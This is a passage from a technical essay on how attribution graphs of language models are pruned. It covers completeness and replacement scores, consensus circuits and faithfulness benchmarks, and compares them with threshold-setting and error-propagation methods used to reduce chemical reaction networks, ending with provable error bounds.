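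Completeness is the more lenient score, because it gives partial credit for a path that ends in an error after several explained steps. How lenient it is depends on the length of the paths. A walk can land on an error node only once, at its end, so with L for the average number of steps,

$$C = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{L}$$

Longer paths raise completeness even if the same share of them end in errors. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report nearly equal completeness with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and with per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. By the formula, the average path has about 2.0 steps in the first graph and 2.9 in the second, and the extra steps raise the second graph's completeness almost to the level of the first. The replacement score is therefore safer for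 comparing graphs built from different kinds of features.

Both scores use the same absolute, normalised weights as the pruning and involve no ablation, so they measure only how much of the graph's account of the computation is left after pruning.

### What the default threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues published the trade-off for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

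| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Each further cut lowers completeness more per node removed. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.12. These numbers give no particular reason to choose 0.8, and someone willing to examine the 137 nodes left at 0.9 would have good reason to stop there.

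Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret.

The diagrams in Ameisen and colleagues' paper are much smaller than even the pruned graphs, often with only a dozen or so boxes. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring". For example, when the model adds two numbers, some features indicate only that the prompt is a maths problem. They suggest that future work could compare families of similar prompts and set aside the features common to all the prompts in a family. Until someone does this, a reader can't tell whether a diagram omits only boring features or also a second mechanism.

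Ameisen and colleagues defend the graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they check by intervening on the underlying model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph suggests. They warn against reading much into the 8 itself. It matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

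This is a reasonable defence of what a graph shows, but it doesn't protect against what the graph leaves out, because researchers don't know to test a node they can't see. Ameisen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with inactive features, which never enter the graph. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off, and whether they are off helps determine whether the model makes up an answer. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

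### Other ways to cut

Pruning a whole graph by a single ranking can remove entire regions of it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, avoid this by pruning each pair of layers separately. They study model failures on standard benchmarks, including agent tasks that average more than 12,000 tokens of context. Their nodes are whole hidden states, one for each layer and token, instead of features. For each pair of layers, they keep the edges with the largest absolute values until these make up a fixed share of the total, then discard every node that has no remaining path to the final prediction. This protects layers whose values are small, but a pair of layers with little effect on the answer keeps the same share of its total as an important one. Tan and colleagues also offer a single cut-off for all layers, which they recommend when values are comparable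 across layers.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) raise a similar concern about image generators in *DifFRACT*. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], processes text and image in two separate streams. Text features matter mostly in the early layers and image features in the deep ones, so pruning by one global ranking could remove a whole stream from some layers. Mazur and colleagues keep the 80% and 98% thresholds but apply them to each stream separately, and they never prune error nodes.

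They also add a check that Ameisen and colleagues don't report. Each of their graphs explains the input $h$ of one target feature. Before any pruning, the contributions of all sources should add up exactly to this input, apart from a constant $b$ that collects the biases. After pruning they don't, and the relative error

$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_s A_{s \to t} - (h - b)\right|}{|h - b|}$$

shows how far off the sum is. Mazur and colleagues computed δ for 86 graphs. Its mean rose from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. It wasn't zero before pruning because the procedure skips very small contributions to save computing time. The worst graphs were about 30% off both before and after.

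This *conservation check* takes little compute and, unlike influence, accounts for the signs of the edges. The five-node example shows why keeping error nodes matters. If we drop only c, the inputs of d add up to 5 instead of 6, so δ is 17%. If we drop e as well, the two losses cancel and δ is zero, even though the graph has lost two of d's three inputs. Cancellation can also happen among ordinary features, and Mazur and colleagues found graphs in which pruning lowered δ. They treat this as an artefact of the measure, not an improvement. The check also covers only the edges that lead directly into the target, so it can't detect a loss further back in the graph.

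### Pruning by budget

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) prunes features first and describes only those that remain, because asking a language model to describe millions of features is expensive and most of them have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. The researcher sets a limit of K feature occurrences per prompt, rather than a share of influence. An occurrence is one feature at one token position.

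To rank the occurrences, PIE compares a prompt with a corrupted version of it. The score of feature f at position t is

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes at place $s$ in the model, and the gradient is the sensitivity of the output measure $\mathcal{L}$ to a small change there. The score estimates how much restoring this one occurrence would help restore the original output.

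Chen and colleagues then test the selected features by running the replacement model with only those features. They measure faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}{\mathcal{L}(\text{full}) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer (a logit is an output's score before the model converts it to a probability), $C$ is the pruned circuit and $\varnothing$ the fully corrupted baseline. A score of 1 means that the circuit restores the full preference for the right answer.

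On indirect object identification, 50 occurrences gave a faithfulness of 0.27 in Llama-3.2-1B, and 200 gave 0.43. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the figures were 0.29 and 0.55, with large differences between prompts. So a graph small enough to read may recover only about half of the preference it is supposed to explain, or less. These figures aren't comparable with the acronym graph's completeness of 0.70 for 55 nodes, because that score was calculated by adding up edges, without ablation.

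Ranking features one at a time has another weakness, which Chen and colleagues call synergy. In the earlier example, d had a threshold of 6.5 and received 6 from b and 1 from c, so only the two together could switch it on. PIE measures this as

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where M is how much of the output a set of features restores. If M is 1 when d is on and 0 when it is off, the synergy is 1. Testing all pairs would take too long, so PIE tests only the features near the cut-off, each with eight partners from the features that are already safe.

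This correction raised faithfulness in Llama from 0.27 to 0.30 at a budget of 50 and made no difference at 200. Chen and colleagues estimate that 50 occurrences chosen this way are as good as 75 chosen by the simpler rankings. That is useful if each description costs money, but the gain is small compared with the remaining shortfall in faithfulness.

### Edges that survive many thresholds

If the threshold is arbitrary, one response is to try many and keep what they agree on. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this with a single attribution graph and a set of configurations, each of which pairs a node threshold with an edge threshold. The *stability score* of an edge is the share of the B configurations in which it survives:

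$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big]$$

where $E^{(b)}$ is the set of edges that configuration b keeps. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges that survive in at least half of the configurations, but not in all, "contingent" and treats the rest as noise.

If each configuration is stricter than the last at both thresholds, every pruned graph contains the next, and the consensus is the strictest graph. Parekh confirmed this with three such configurations, whose consensus matched a single configuration on every prompt. Making one threshold stricter while loosening the other avoids this problem. For example, a node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of their edges, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes but a smaller share of their edges.

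Parekh ran nine such configurations on short factual questions, such as capitals and arithmetic, using 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the pruned graphs shared only about a third of their combined edges. The consensus was usually a new circuit, matching a single configuration on 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts. Parekh reports that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union of all configurations. The extra computation took 0.19 seconds, or 5.5% of the time needed to build the graph.

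Parekh measures how much the small circuit retains by dividing the summed absolute weights of its edges by the sum for the full graph. The consensus circuit retained 81% in Gemma and 89% in Llama. It retained more than an equal number of edges chosen by influence on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of 20 Llama prompts.

It is harder to understand why an equal number of edges drawn at random from the union retained more influence than the consensus on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts. If the consensus is a fortieth of the union, a random draw of that size should hold about a fortieth of the union's weight, far less than 81%. Either Parekh's score differs from the published definition, or the circuits on those prompts were much larger than the average suggests. The retained-influence figures deserve some caution until this is clear.

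Activation patching provides better evidence because it does change the model's activity. For each of 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the consensus nodes' activations with those from another prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The mean shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Patching every node in the union, which Parekh calls the oracle, gave 34.2. The consensus recovered 57% of the oracle's effect, so it clearly contains some of the nodes that matter but not all of them.

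Stability does not measure accuracy, because all the configurations prune the same graph, with the same features, frozen attention and influence scores. If the transcoder has learned a misleading feature, that feature's edges can survive every threshold. An important edge can also survive none of them. In the earlier example of feature d, with its threshold of 6.5 but without the error node, nodes a and b account for 93% of the total influence on d, so every node threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 drops c. The edge from c to d therefore gets a stability score of zero, even though ablating c switches d off.

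In Parekh's analysis of 20 prompts, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. CIRCUS adapts stability selection, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's 2010 statistical technique, which repeatedly resamples the data and under certain assumptions limits the number of false selections. CIRCUS varies the analyst's settings instead of resampling the data, and Parekh says that this guarantee doesn't carry over. A high stability score means only that a colleague using slightly different settings would also see the edge, but a low score is still a good reason not to base an explanation on that edge.

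### Scoring every size at once

Another way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to test circuits of many sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) takes a ranking of attention heads and MLPs, or of the connections between them, and scores it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. At each size, the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and computes faithfulness with the same kind of formula as PIE. Two scores summarise the resulting curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) as the area under the curve (higher is better) and the *circuit-model distance* (CMD) as the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

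Some components work against the right answer. Leaving them out of a circuit raises its CPR score, because the circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The same difference worsens its CMD score, so CMD is a closer measure of whether a simplified graph misrepresents the model.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the existing scoring method and tried to improve how edges are selected. When they recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign on indirect object identification, so the same edge seemed helpful in one sample and harmful in another. They filtered out these edges when optimising for CPR. They also replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact optimisation that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. Combined with a minimum share of positive edges, this improved CMD only from 0.0308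 to 0.0294 in GPT-2 small and worsened it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 in Gemma-2-2B. The optimiser was much better at maximising the total score, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. If influence scores have the same problem, a better threshold for attribution graphs won't help much either.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores used to rank components. At each training step, the method draws a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, replaces the others with their activations from a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because k keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking that has to work at every size. It ranked first on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for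 the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference several times over. The method is very good at finding components that favour the right answer, but the circuits it produces are not faithful small copies of the model.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so an exaggerated result at one circuit size can hide a failure at another. The score also depends mostly on large circuits. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the components, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there. Circuits with less than 1% of the components, the only ones a person could hope to read, account for less than 1% of the range.

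They propose a score called *compactness*, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the contrasting one and averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, circuits below 1% would make up a third of the range covered by the same ten sizes. Each case counts for at most 1, so a circuit can no longer raise its score by exaggerating its preference for the right answer. But compactness measures only which of the two answers the circuit prefers, so a circuit can score well even if that preference has the wrong strength or arises for the wrong reasons.

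Researchers could plot similar curves for attribution graphs. PIE's five budgets already give points on such a curve, and Arora and colleagues have extended the benchmark to individual neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. A curve helps researchers compare ways of ranking nodes without first agreeing on a threshold. To publish a readable graph, they still have to pick one size, but they can then report the graph's measured faithfulness along with its number of nodes.

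## How chemists decide which species to drop

Chemists also score the nodes of a graph and drop those below a threshold, but they set the threshold by running the reduced network and measuring its error. They first choose an *observable*, the quantity that the reduction has to preserve. For fuels this is usually the ignition delay, the time a hot mixture of fuel and air takes to catch fire. They also choose a range of conditions and the largest error they will accept. Then they simulate the detailed network under a sample of those conditions, record the rate of every reaction at many moments, and compute the scores from these rates.

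### How strongly one species depends on another

The scoring uses a *directed relation graph*, which Lu and Law introduced in *A directed relation graph method for mechanism reduction* (2005). Its nodes are species, and an edge from A to B means that A depends on B, so the arrows point the opposite way from those in an attribution graph. The strength of the edge estimates how much dropping B, along with all its reactions, would disturb the rate at which A forms or disappears:

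$$r^{\text{DRG}}_{AB} = \frac{\sum_i |\nu_{A,i}\,\omega_i|\,\delta^i_B}{\sum_i |\nu_{A,i}\,\omega_i|}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the net rate of reaction i, and $\nu_{A,i}$ is the number of A molecules that the reaction produces (negative if it consumes them). The factor $\delta^i_B$ is 1 if B takes part in the reaction and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is therefore the share of A's total production and consumption that involves B.

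The analyst picks a few *target species*, such as the fuel and oxygen. The method starts from these, follows every edge stronger than the threshold, and keeps all the species it reaches. Lu and Law used this method to reduce a network for burning ethylene from 70 species and 463 reactions to 33 species and 205 reactions.

Pepiot and Pitsch (2008), in *Automatic Strategies to Model Transportation Fuel Surrogates*, argue that adding production and consumption together can be misleading. Suppose the network produces 10 units of A per second and consumes 10, and that B takes part in all of the consumption but none of the production. Without B, A would pile up at 10 units per second instead of staying constant. Lu and Law's coefficient is only 10/20 = 0.5. Pepiot and Pitsch replace it with the *direct interaction coefficient*:

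$$r_{AB} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \nu_{A,i}\,\omega_i\,\delta^i_B\right|}{\max(P_A,\, C_A)}$$

where $P_A$ and $C_A$ are the total rates at which the network produces and consumes A. In the example, the new coefficient is 10/10 = 1. It always lies between 0 and 1, because the net effect of B's reactions can't exceed the larger of the two totals. Dividing by A's own net rate would not work, because that rate approaches zero when production and consumption balance.

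Since the numerator keeps the signs, B's contributions can cancel. In the two hydrogen reactions from the first section, H + O₂ → OH + O and O + H₂ → OH + H, let the rates be 4 and 3. The oxygen atom takes part in both, so the dependence of H on O is |3 − 4|/4 = 0.25, and it would be zero if the rates were equal. But we saw that nothing burns without the oxygen atom. The graph still captures this through O₂, because H depends on O₂ with strength 4/4 = 1 and O₂ depends on O with strength 1. The path from H to O is therefore strong even though the direct edge is weak.

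### From edges to paths

Lu and Law's method in effect judges a path by its weakest edge, since a path survives only if every edge on it exceeds the threshold. Pepiot and Pitsch instead multiply the coefficients along the path, on the assumption that an error shrinks as it passes from species to species. They then take the strongest path:

$$r_{AB,p} = \prod_{j} r_{S_j S_{j+1}}, \qquad R_{AB} = \max_{\text{paths } p}\, r_{AB,p}$$

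where $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are the species along path p from A to B. This is the *directed relation graph with error propagation*.

In their example, target A depends on B with a strength of 0.05 and on D with a strength of 0.04, while B depends on C with a strength of 0.05. The weakest-edge rule drops D first. The product rule drops C long before D, because an error in C reaches A only through B, which gives C a score of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

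The rules also differ when there are several paths. The following network has the same shape as one in Niemeyer and colleagues, with made-up numbers:

```
A ──0.5──▶ B ──0.2──▶ D
A ──0.8──▶ C ──0.1──▶ D
           C ──0.5──▶ E ──0.3──▶ D
```

| Path | Product | Weakest edge |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → D | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 |
| A → C → D | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 |
| A → C → E → D | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.3 |

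The largest product is 0.12, and the products sum to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.2, Pepiot and Pitsch's rule drops D, while a rule that sums over paths keeps it. Lu and Law's rule also keeps it, because every edge on the third path is at least 0.3.

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, finds the strongest path exactly, because maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors. Some earlier programs used simpler searches that could miss the strongest path and so underestimate a species' importance. Niemeyer and Sung (2016), in *On the importance of graph search algorithms for DRGEP-based mechanism reduction methods*, shuffled the order of the species in a network for n-heptane, a component of petrol, and the simpler searches produced different reduced networks from the same chemistry. Niemeyer and colleagues had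 used one of these searches in 2010, so some of the exact species counts below may depend on the order in which the species were listed.

### How this compares with influence

The influence score of Ameisen and colleagues also multiplies normalised strengths along paths, but it sums over the paths instead of taking the maximum. The sum seems better for a node that acts through many weak paths, because twenty paths with a strength of 0.02 each add up to 0.4, while their maximum is 0.02.

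Chemists can't simply replace the maximum over paths with the sum, because their graphs contain loops. If a fuel F turns only into R, and R comes only from F, each depends on the other with a strength of 1. A path can then go back and forth between them any number of times without getting weaker, so the sum over all such paths is infinite, while the maximum is still 1. An attribution graph has no loops, so the sum is always finite.

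The normalisation differs too. The influence weights into a node add up to 1, whereas A's coefficients in the example add up to 1.3, because a reaction that involves both B and C counts fully towards each. If B and C were A's only inputs, the influence calculation would divide both coefficients by 1.3. The sum for D would fall from 0.30 to 0.23, which is still enough to keep D.

Influence ignores signs, as Lu and Law's coefficient does, so it has the weakness that Pepiot and Pitsch identified. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source and −5 from another. Each source gets a weight of 0.5, although removing either one would change the feature's input from 0 to 5 or −5. Dividing by the larger of the positive and negative totals would give each a weight of 1. Researchers could easily try this on attribution graphs, but the weights would no longer add up to 1, so influence could no longer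 be interpreted as the probability of a random walk.

Influence also describes a single prompt, whereas a chemist scores a species at every recorded moment under every sampled condition and keeps the highest score. A species that matters only briefly, or only in cold mixtures, can therefore survive. Because the coefficients are ratios, they can stay large when a target has almost run out and its reactions hardly matter. Pepiot and Pitsch correct for this by multiplying each score by a factor $\alpha_T$ between 0 and 1, which measures how active target T is at that moment compared with its own peak:

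$$R_S = \max_{T,\,k,\,t}\; \alpha_T\, R_{TS}$$

where T runs over the targets, k over the conditions and t over time. This scaling makes a real difference. With both Dijkstra's algorithm and the scaling, Niemeyer and Sung reduced n-heptane to 131 species, compared with 173 in the 2010 study for the same 30% error limit. Dijkstra's algorithm without the scaling gave no such improvement over the other searches.

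There is good evidence that the product rule ranks unimportant species correctly. Pepiot and Pitsch removed each species in turn from a detailed network for iso-octane, another component of petrol, and measured the resulting error in the predicted amount of fuel. The error closely matched the species' scores under the product rule, but matched their scores under the weakest-edge rule much less closely. However, Niemeyer and colleagues found that in n-heptane, the relation between score and measured error was highly nonlinear among the borderline species that survived the first cut, so a higher threshold would have removed some important species before unimportant ones.

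The practical gain over Lu and Law's method is modest. Ansys' *Error Propagation Extension to DRG (DRGEP)*, a manual page for commercial simulation software, reports that the newer method leaves about 10% fewer species under many conditions.

### A threshold set by measured error

The greater difference from attribution graphs is in how chemists choose the threshold. Niemeyer and colleagues start with a low one, such as 0.01, drop every species below it, and simulate ignition with the species that remain. They compare the result with the detailed network:

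$$\delta = \max_{k \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\left|\tau^k_{\text{det}} - \tau^k_{\text{skel}}\right|}{\tau^k_{\text{det}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of starting conditions, and $\tau^k_{\text{det}}$ and $\tau^k_{\text{skel}}$ are the ignition delays of the detailed and reduced networks under condition k. If δ is below the limit, chemists raise the threshold and try again. If δ exceeds the limit on the first attempt, they lower the threshold. Because δ is the worst error, good results under some conditions can't offset a failure under another. But δ covers only the conditions in $\mathcal{D}$, and a guarantee for the conditions in between requires a proof.

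With the limit at 30% throughout, this procedure chose very different thresholds:

| Fuel and temperature range | Species before | Threshold | Species after | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-heptane, 600–1600 K | 561 | 0.01 | 173 | 28% |
| iso-octane, 600–1600 K | 857 | 0.004 | 232 | 15% |
| n-decane, 600–1600 K | 2,115 | 0.0014 | 381 | 27% |
| n-decane, 1000–1300 K | 2,115 | 0.007 | 68 | 24% |

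The highest threshold is about seven times the lowest. If Niemeyer and colleagues had applied the n-heptane threshold to n-decane over the same temperatures, they would have exceeded their limit or come close to it. This is a reason to doubt that a single influence threshold, such as the default of 80%, causes similar errors on different prompts.

Pepiot and Pitsch reduced a network of 850 species for iso-octane and found that they needed 234 species to keep the worst error in ignition delay below 5%, and 196 to keep it at about 15%. The reduction stopped at 15%, well short of its limit, probably because errors in these networks often jump and the next step exceeded the limit. With 138 species, the average error was still below 15%. The smallest network that ignited in every case had 129 species, so the average error was little indication of how close the 138-species network was to failing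 completely.

Researchers could set the threshold for an attribution graph in the same way. They would choose a set of prompts and a maximum acceptable change in the output, then ablate everything below the threshold and run the model on every prompt. They would raise the threshold until the largest change on any prompt reached that maximum. PIE also relies on ablation but fixes the number of features, whereas chemists fix the error and let it determine how many species remain.

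### Testing borderline species one at a time

Since the scores become unreliable above the first cut, Niemeyer and colleagues add a second stage that measures the effect of each removal directly. Species that score above an upper threshold, typically between 0.2 and 0.4, stay in the network automatically. Those between the two thresholds are "limbo" species, which go through the following steps:

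1. Remove one limbo species, simulate ignition under all conditions, record the worst error $\delta_{B,\text{ind}}$, and put the species back. Repeat this for every limbo species.
2. Keep any species whose removal alone exceeds the error limit.
3. Rank the others by $\delta_B = |\delta_{B,\text{ind}} - \delta_{\text{DRGEP}}|$, where $\delta_{\text{DRGEP}}$ is the error after the first stage.
4. Remove them in that order, starting with the smallest $\delta_B$, and measure the total error each time. Stop when it reaches the limit.

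The third step ranks species by the change in the error because removing an important species can reduce the error. Suppose the first stage has left an error of 27%, and removing B would reduce it to 10%. B affects ignition, and removing it helps only because two errors partly cancel. Ranking by the error itself would remove B early, whereas its $\delta_B$ of 17 percentage points puts it near the end. However, $\delta_B$ can be zero even when removing B changes ignition. If ignition goes from 20% too late to 20% too early, the error is 20% in both cases.

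For n-heptane, the second stage tested 119 limbo species and removed 65, which reduced the network from 173 species to 108. The worst error fell from 28% to 27%.

The upper threshold can exempt species from testing even when they could be removed. An older two-stage method used Lu and Law's graph for its first stage and automatically kept 129 species of the n-heptane network. Niemeyer and colleagues' method removed 46 of these and still met the same limit. The older scores didn't account for distance from the targets, so many remote species scored too high and were never tested.

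### Why harmless removals can do harm together

A species that can be dropped on its own may still be needed once others are gone. Pepiot and Pitsch give an example in which a species A turns into four products, S₁ to S₄, at equal rates. A depends on each product with a strength of 0.25, and dropping any one of them lowers A's consumption by a quarter. A threshold of 0.3 would drop all four, and then nothing would consume A.

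Here the losses at least add up predictably. Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 2 receives an input of 3 from each of two other features. Removing either input leaves the feature active, so both seem dispensable, but removing both switches it off. Language models contain this kind of redundancy, for example in the backup heads of GPT-2 small.

One remedy is to update the scores as species are removed. Pepiot and Pitsch's group-based coefficient counts the reactions of all the species already dropped together with those of the next candidate. After S₁ is dropped, the coefficient for S₂ rises to 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.3 the method drops only one of the four products. Pepiot and Pitsch also check for species that the reduced network would still produce but no longer consume, because mass would collect in them. In a test on iso-octane, the error in the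 final amount of carbon monoxide quickly reached a few percent and kept growing without these two safeguards, but stayed extremely small with them.

A remedy that takes more computation is to repeat the measurements after every removal. Niemeyer and Sung (2014), in *Reduced chemistry for a gasoline surrogate valid at engine-relevant conditions*, compared this "greedy" method with a single initial ranking. They started from 1,388 species and allowed an error of 10%. For low-temperature engine conditions, the single ranking left 344 species and the greedy method left 233. For high-temperature conditions, they left 330 and 99. All four networks stayed within the error limit, so at high temperatures the outdated ranking kept more than 200 unnecessary species.

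Removing 65 of 119 species takes roughly 184 rounds of simulation if the chemist ranks them once, but more than 5,600 if the chemist measures every remaining species again after each removal. Pruned attribution graphs are small enough for repeated measurement. The acronym graph from the previous section has 55 nodes at the default threshold, so removing them all one by one and remeasuring each time would take 1,540 rounds.

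Even the greedy method tests only one removal at a time, so it can't find a pair of species that should be removed together. Li, He and colleagues, in *Development of skeletal chemical mechanisms with coupled species sensitivity analysis method*, remove strongly coupled species as a unit. Nagy and Turányi, in *Reduction of very large reaction mechanisms*, choose whole sets of species by their simulation error. They found this more effective than several versions of the directed relation graph, including the one with error propagation. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, it takes about ten times as much computing time as other methods.

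### What an error limit allows

Niemeyer and colleagues made two reduced versions of their 2,115-species network for n-decane, a component of diesel and jet fuel, both with an error limit of 30%. The first, for temperatures from 600 to 1600 K and pressures from 1 to 20 atmospheres, kept 202 species and 846 reactions and had a worst error of 25%. The second, for only 1000 to 1300 K at atmospheric pressure, kept 51 species and 256 reactions and had a worst error of 27%. Both covered mixtures with half to one and a half times as much fuel as the available oxygen can burn completely.

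Narrowing the conditions cut the network to a quarter of the size with about the same error. A network for hot mixtures can leave out the more complicated reactions through which fuels burn at low temperatures. The larger network is still too big for full three-dimensional engine simulations, but Niemeyer and colleagues consider the smaller one usable as it is.

The second stage of the broad reduction removed 179 species, nearly half of the network, yet the worst error fell from 27% to 25%. Removing them can't have made the network a better description of the chemistry, so some of the errors must have cancelled. Several larger errors can therefore produce a low measured error, as in the conservation check for attribution graphs.

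Two reductions for iso-octane suggest that 30% may be too generous. *Skeletal Kinetic Mechanism Generation and Uncertainty Analysis for Combustion of Iso-octane* (2018) reduces a 116-species network to one with 63 species and a worst error of 7.2%, and to another with 51 species and a worst error of 28.5%. Removing the last 12 species made the worst error about four times as large. Ignition delays and flame speeds from both reduced networks still agreed well with those from the detailed one.

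The study then varied the rate constants within their uncertainty and compared the spread of ignition delays. The 63-species network had much the same spread as the detailed one, and the same reactions mattered most in both. The 51-species network's spread differed significantly, and further analysis showed that the structure of the reaction system had changed. Changing a rate constant is an intervention on the network, so this comparison is close to a test of mechanistic faithfulness. The 51-species network failed it even though its output met a 30% limit.

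### What remains a choice

The error limit determines the threshold, but the limit itself is still arbitrary. Niemeyer and colleagues used 30% in 2010, Pepiot and Pitsch aimed for about 15%, and Niemeyer and Sung used 10% for the petrol mixture. All of them leave the limit to the user.

The analyst also chooses the targets. Niemeyer and colleagues used the fuel, oxygen and nitrogen. Adding the hydrogen atom made the final networks slightly smaller for n-heptane and iso-octane but made no difference for n-decane. They say the choice of targets needs more study. A poor choice makes the ranking less efficient, but it can't push the error in ignition delay past the limit under the tested conditions, because chemists still measure that error by simulation. Pruning an attribution graph by influence alone includes no such check on the ranking.

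The choice of observable and conditions matters more. A species may hardly affect ignition but be essential for predicting a pollutant, and a method that measures only ignition delay will drop it. As for the conditions, Niemeyer and Sung (2014), in *Mechanism reduction for multicomponent surrogates*, compared two ways of reducing a network for a mixture of three fuels. Reducing each fuel's chemistry separately and then combining the results gave a larger network than reducing the mixture directly, yet it still lacked important reactions between the fuels. Graphs built from separate prompts could similarly miss interactions between two mechanisms that occur only when a single prompt triggers both.

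Readers can at least inspect these choices. An engineer who needs ignition delays accurate to within 5% can see that a network with a 30% error limit is unsuitable.

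## When dropping nodes has a provable error limit

The chemists' error limits in the previous section were measured in simulations, so they may not hold under conditions that nobody simulated. An *error bound* is a proved upper limit on the difference between the full and the simplified system. For attribution graphs, a simple bound follows because a node's incoming edge weights add up to its input.

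### The cancellation ratio

Suppose an output y is the sum of contributions A₁, A₂ and so on, and we drop those in a set D while every other node keeps its recorded value. The output then changes by the sum of the dropped contributions, which can't be larger than the sum of their absolute values. Dividing by |y| gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i \in D} A_i\right|}{|y|} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i \in D} |A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}}_{\rho} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum_i |A_i|}{\left|\sum_i A_i\right|}}_{\kappa}$$

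The first factor, ρ, is the dropped nodes' share of the total absolute contribution. The second, κ, is the *cancellation ratio*. It equals 1 if all contributions have the same sign and grows as positive and negative contributions cancel.

If an output has contributions of +5, −4 and +1, their sum is 2 and their absolute values add up to 10, so κ is 5. Dropping the smallest contribution removes only 10% of the absolute total, but the output falls from 2 to 1. This 50% error equals the bound, 0.1 × 5. To guarantee an error of at most 5%, we could drop at most 1% of the absolute total. An influence threshold doesn't take κ into account, because it divides each node's inputs by their absolute total.

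The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. If we drop +5 and −4 instead, ρ is 0.9 and the bound is 450%, but the two losses nearly cancel and the output again falls from 2 to 1.

If y is a logit, its relative error means little, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The absolute error in the difference between two logits is a better quantity to bound, and this difference is also a sum of contributions. If the 2 in the example is the right answer's logit minus that of the only other answer, the right answer has a probability of 88%, and dropping the smallest contribution lowers this to 73%.

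How much such an error matters depends on the observable. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. Its average score on multiple-choice tests fell only from 69.3 to 64.3, but its average on tasks that require a written answer fell from 22.3 to 0.8. They found that pruning changed hidden states and logits little, but the conversion to probabilities amplified the changes, which then persisted from token to token. Removing whole layers is much cruder than pruning a graph, but in both cases an error limit on logits or on one next token does not guarantee a limit for the whole answer.

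### Passing errors through the layers

When we drop nodes by ablation, the nodes after them change too, and the bound has to follow these changes through the graph. Let D be the dropped nodes and K the kept ones, and let $\varepsilon_s$ be a bound on the error in the activation of a kept node s. The input of a later node t loses the contributions of the dropped nodes and also inherits the errors of the kept ones. Its error is therefore at most

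$$\eta_t = \sum_{s \in D} |A_{s \to t}| + \sum_{s \in K} |w_{s \to t}|\,\varepsilon_s$$

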